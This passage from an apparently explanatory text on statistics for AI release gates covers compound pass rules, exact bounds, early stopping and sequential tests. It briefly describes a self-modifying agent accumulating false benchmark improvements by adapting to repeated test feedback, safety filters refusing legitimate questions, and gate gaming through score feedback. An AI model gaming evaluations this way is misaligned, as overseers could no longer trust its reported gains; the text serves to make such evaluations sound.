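These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on real release gates. Pollanen proves that, within the model, requiring more passes always raises precision, so a team that considers only precision will require a pass on every test. He recommends the most lenient rule that meets the precision target. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes gives 99.6% precision and accepts nearly every good model, while requiring all 20 accepts only 36% of them. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes gives only 86% precision.

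A team that guesses the correlation wrong can badly misjudge its gate. In another of Pollanen's examples, 2% of 500 candidates are acceptable, and the gate requires a candidate to pass all 12 tests. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers precision from 94% to 62% and raises the expected number of bad releases from 0.4 to 4.3.

This doesn't contradict the intersection-union result, which keeps the false-pass rate at or below *α* whatever the correlation. A correlated test only adds less protection. Pollanen's tests are also imperfect indicators of one common standard. He warns that an *r*-of-*k* rule doesn't justify waiving requirements that are each mandatory, as the coding and medical benchmarks above are.

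To replace assumptions with evidence, Pollanen offers a certificate based on exact bounds. The team collects candidates already known to be acceptable or unacceptable and runs them through a shortlist of *J* gates. For each gate, it computes an exact upper bound *U* on *q* and an exact lower bound *L* on σ, each with error level δ/(2*J*). By the same addition of chances as in Bonferroni's correction, all 2*J* bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Putting them into the formula gives a lower bound on precision,

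$$\frac{L}{L + (n_-/n_+)\,U}.$$

The team can then choose any gate on the shortlist whose bound meets the target, without a further correction, but certifying a gate can take a lot of data. With 20 gates, a 5% error level, 100 bad candidates for each good one and a lower bound of 30% on sensitivity, certifying 99% precision takes about 221,000 known bad candidates, none of which may get through. The ratio of bad to good candidates affects this number much more than the size of the shortlist does. A single gate would still need about 122,000, while 20 gates with equal numbers of good and bad candidates would need only about 2,200.

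### Exact bounds inside compound rules

*RUBRICWORLD* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an all-of rule to improve the scoring instructions of a language model that grades students' answers. The system accepts an edit only if the exact lower bound on the share of targeted grading errors it corrects is at least 80%, and the exact upper bound on the share of correct decisions it turns into errors is at most 8%. The second condition must hold separately at each score boundary chosen beforehand, such as the line between a 3 and a 4. Each round uses fresh answers.

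With three boundaries, the rule has four bounds, and Pu and colleagues give each a quarter of the 5% error level. To pass, even a system with perfect results then needs at least 20 initial errors and 53 initially correct decisions. With fewer of either, the rule returns "unsupported" instead of "rejected", which is a useful distinction because no result could have passed.

Splitting the error level makes all four published bounds reliable at once, but accepting an edit doesn't require the split. A bad edit violates at least one condition, so by the intersection-union argument each bound could use the full 5%, and the minimum numbers would be 14 and 36. Repeated editing is different because each round is another chance to accept a bad edit. For a joint guarantee over five rounds, Pu and colleagues' split raises the minimums to 27 and 72 per round. They make no such guarantee for runs that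 don't use this split.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) combines bounds in a two-of-six rule. The study tests three filters on each of two models that answer biology questions, which gives six combinations. A combination qualifies only if the exact upper bound on the share of legitimate questions that it refuses, edits or answers with a warning is at most 20%. It must also intervene measurably more often on risky questions than on matching harmless ones, and have nearly complete data. Each filter has 22 possible sensitivity settings, so the six combinations have 132 upper bounds, each with an error level of 5%/132, or about 0.04%.

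Such a correction can widen the bounds considerably. In an exploratory stage with 24 combinations and 528 bounds, a combination that intervened on none of 90 legitimate questions had an upper bound of 9.8%, compared with 3.3% for a single uncorrected bound. Adding combinations can also change the results for those already in the comparison. When Mahato recalculated an earlier analysis of 16 combinations as part of the 24, one filter had to move to a less active setting, and the gap between its intervention rates on risky and harmless questions fell from 57 percentage points to 28.

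In the main study, exactly two of the six combinations qualified, so the result met the rule. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and the model's provider had already refused all 47 risky questions before they reached either filter. One filter left the gap between risky and harmless questions unchanged, and the other reduced it by 4.3 points. The two passes therefore had the same cause and are not separate confirmations of the filters.

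Both combinations later failed the 20% limit on 104 new pairs of questions, intervening on 42 and 31 of the harmless questions, with upper bounds of 52% and 41%. The original bound covered ordinary laboratory questions, whereas the new questions were harmless counterparts of dangerous ones. Correcting for multiple tests does not protect against a change in the type of question.

### Testing again and again on the same benchmark

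The Bonferroni correction for 20 candidates assumes that the candidates were designed without using the benchmark's results. An AI agent that repeatedly modifies itself and keeps the changes that score better breaks this assumption. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* identifies three sources of false improvements: picking the best of several modifications in a round, testing over many rounds, and adapting later modifications to earlier results on the same items.

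The paper's method, REUSE, tells the agent only which modification it accepted, if any, and never a score. The benchmark can then influence the search only through the history of decisions. For any given history, the next modifications would be the same whatever the items were, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE divides the error level among all the histories that could have occurred. With *K* modifications per round, a test in round *t* after *m* acceptances gets

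$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(m+1)(m+2)\,\binom{t-1}{m}\,K^{m+1}}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of rounds in which the earlier acceptances could have happened, and the powers of *K* count the possible choices of winning modifications. With eight modifications per round and an *α* of 5%, δ is 0.16% in the first round. In the tenth round, after two acceptances, δ is about two in a billion.

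Each test uses only the items that exactly one of the two versions gets right. If the modification is no better, it gets each of these items right with probability at most one half, so the p-value is a binomial tail. On a 96-item benchmark, a modification would have to get at least ten of these items right without getting any wrong in the first round of the example, and at least 29 in the tenth. The method is meant for large benchmarks. It also certifies the size of an improvement with two exact lower bounds, one on the share of items where the versions differ and one on the share of those items that the new version gets right.

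In the experiments, an agent spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies types of forest. With 2,000 evaluation examples, always accepting the best-looking modification led to 75 false improvements over 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all acceptances. REUSE had none, and its final programs improved by about the same amount, seven percentage points. An even Bonferroni split also had none, but its programs improved by only 2.35 points. The formula doesn't fully explain REUSE's advantage over the even split, because with eight modifications per round, REUSE's error level from the second acceptance onwards is always below the even split's 0.003%. That level would be much higher if the agent first used development data to choose one modification per round, which the method permits.

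REUSE accepted about 96 modifications in those 30 runs. If these were independent, finding no false improvements among them would give an exact upper bound of 3.1% on the rate of false improvements.

The same reasoning applies when a developer keeps submitting new versions to a 96-item gate. If the gate reports only "fail" and testing ends at the first pass, each attempt can only follow a series of fails. Dividing *α* by the planned number of attempts is then enough, and with 20 attempts, each needs 88 correct answers to pass. If the gate also reports the score, the developer can use it to choose the next version. With two attempts, the first has a passing count of 85, so a fail can come with any of 85 scores, and the developer could prepare a different second version for each. Covering all of them would raise the second passing count from 85 to 90. This is a worst case, and according to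 the REUSE paper, studies of real benchmarks often find less overfitting than such theory allows.

### Why testing until the bound clears breaks the 5% limit

Evaluators may want to stop early to save money, or add items when a model has narrowly failed. The exact bound allows neither, because it requires the number of items to be fixed in advance. If evaluators recompute the bound after every item and stop as soon as it exceeds the threshold, a model gets many chances to pass by luck.

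For an 80% threshold, we can calculate exactly how much early stopping raises the false-pass rate. The lower bound can first clear the threshold after 14 correct answers in a row, which a model with exactly 80% accuracy achieves 4.4% of the time. The next chance to pass is at item 22, with one mistake. To pass there for the first time, the model must make its only mistake in the first 14 items, which has probability 14 × 0.2 × 0.8²¹, or 2.6%. Together, these two chances already bring the false-pass rate to 7.0% by item 22.

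| Mistakes | Item at which the bound clears | Chance of first passing there | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 22 | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 30 | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 37 | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| 4 to 12 | 44 to 94 | 6.0% | 15.8% |

By item 96, the rate is four times the 3.8% rate for a single test. With no limit on the number of items, a model exactly at the threshold would certainly pass eventually, because its score keeps fluctuating by more than the shrinking margin the bound requires.

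### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed a test during the Second World War that allows a check after every item. It compares two specific true pass rates, such as a threshold of 80% and a good model's 90%. After *r* right answers and *w* wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.2}\right)^{w} = 1.125^{\,r} \times 0.5^{\,w}.$$

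Λ is the same ratio that gave the best passing count for a fixed benchmark, but here the evaluators update it after each answer. They pass the model when Λ reaches an upper boundary, fail it when Λ drops to a lower one, and otherwise give it another item. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) applies this test to words instead of items to estimate how much text is needed to tell which of two language models predicts the text better.

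An upper boundary of 1/*α* = 20 keeps the false-pass rate within 5%. Every sequence of answers that ends in a pass is at least 20 times as likely from the 90% model as from the 80% model. Adding up all these sequences gives

$$P(\text{pass} \mid 80\%) \le \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid 90\%)}{20} \le \frac{1}{20}.$$

By the same argument, with a lower boundary of 0.2, a model at 90% has at most a 20% chance of failing. Wald's own boundaries are slightly closer together, at (1 − 0.2)/0.05 = 16 and 0.2/(1 − 0.05) = 0.21. Using them saves a few items, but the error rates are then only approximately 5% and 20%.

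Taking logarithms turns the boundaries into counts. Each right answer adds 0.118 to the logarithm of Λ, and each wrong one subtracts 0.693. The model therefore passes when

$$r \ge 25.4 + 5.88\,w$$

and fails when

$$r \le 5.88\,w - 13.7.$$

Each mistake takes almost six further right answers to make up.

| Mistakes so far | Pass on reaching item | Fail if it happens by item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | – |
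| 1 | 33 | – |
| 3 | 47 | 6 |
| 5 | 60 | 20 |
| 8 | 81 | 41 |
| 10 | 95 | 55 |

The log-likelihood ratio rises by an average of 0.037 per item for a model at 90% and falls by 0.044 for one at 80%. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 60 items on average for the first model and 30 to 40 for the second. For the test of whether a dangerous capability is absent, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40%. However, a single test can run well past 96 items. If the items run out before the test reaches a decision, the verdict should be "undecided", which leaves the limit on false passes intact.

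The items must come in random order, because if the easy ones come first, a weak model may pass before it reaches the hard ones. The number of items saved also depends on how far apart the models are. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that close comparisons may take almost the full benchmark. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compared language models in ten groups of tasks, using a sequential test for improvement in at least one group. The test needed 80% fewer items where the average advantage was 23 percentage points, and 55% fewer where it was nine.

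### Confidence sequences and planned checks

Wald's test gives a verdict but no bound on the true pass rate. A confidence sequence gives a new lower bound after every item, and with 95% probability none of these bounds is ever above the true rate. Evaluators can therefore stop whenever they like. One way to construct it replaces the single alternative of 90% with an average over all rates *q* above the rate under test:

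$$M = \frac{1}{1-p_0}\int_{p_0}^{1}\left(\frac{q}{p_0}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}\right)^{w}dq.$$

The evaluators reject *p*₀ once *M* reaches 20, for the same reason as before. The lower bound is the lowest rate they have not rejected.

*M* can also be read as the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that the model is better than *p*₀. If the model isn't better, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses such bets to decide whether to accept a new version of a model. As *α* gets smaller, the average number of labelled examples its test needs approaches log(1/*α*) divided by the average increase per example in the logarithm of the gambler's money.

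Allowing the test to stop at any time lowers the bound. For 84 correct out of 96, this sequence gives about 76%, compared with 80.5% for the exact bound. A model that hasn't already passed an 80% threshold needs 87 correct answers to pass at item 96.

Evaluators who need only one early check can plan it in advance and split the error level between that check and the final one. On this benchmark, the model passes halfway with at least 44 of 48 correct, or at the end with at least 85 of 96. The false-pass rate is at most 4.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% passes 78% of the time, compared with 84% under the ordinary rule, and 47% of the time it needs only the first 48 items. The early check is worthwhile if each item takes an expert an hour to grade, but the fixed test is better if running all 96 items costs a few dollars.
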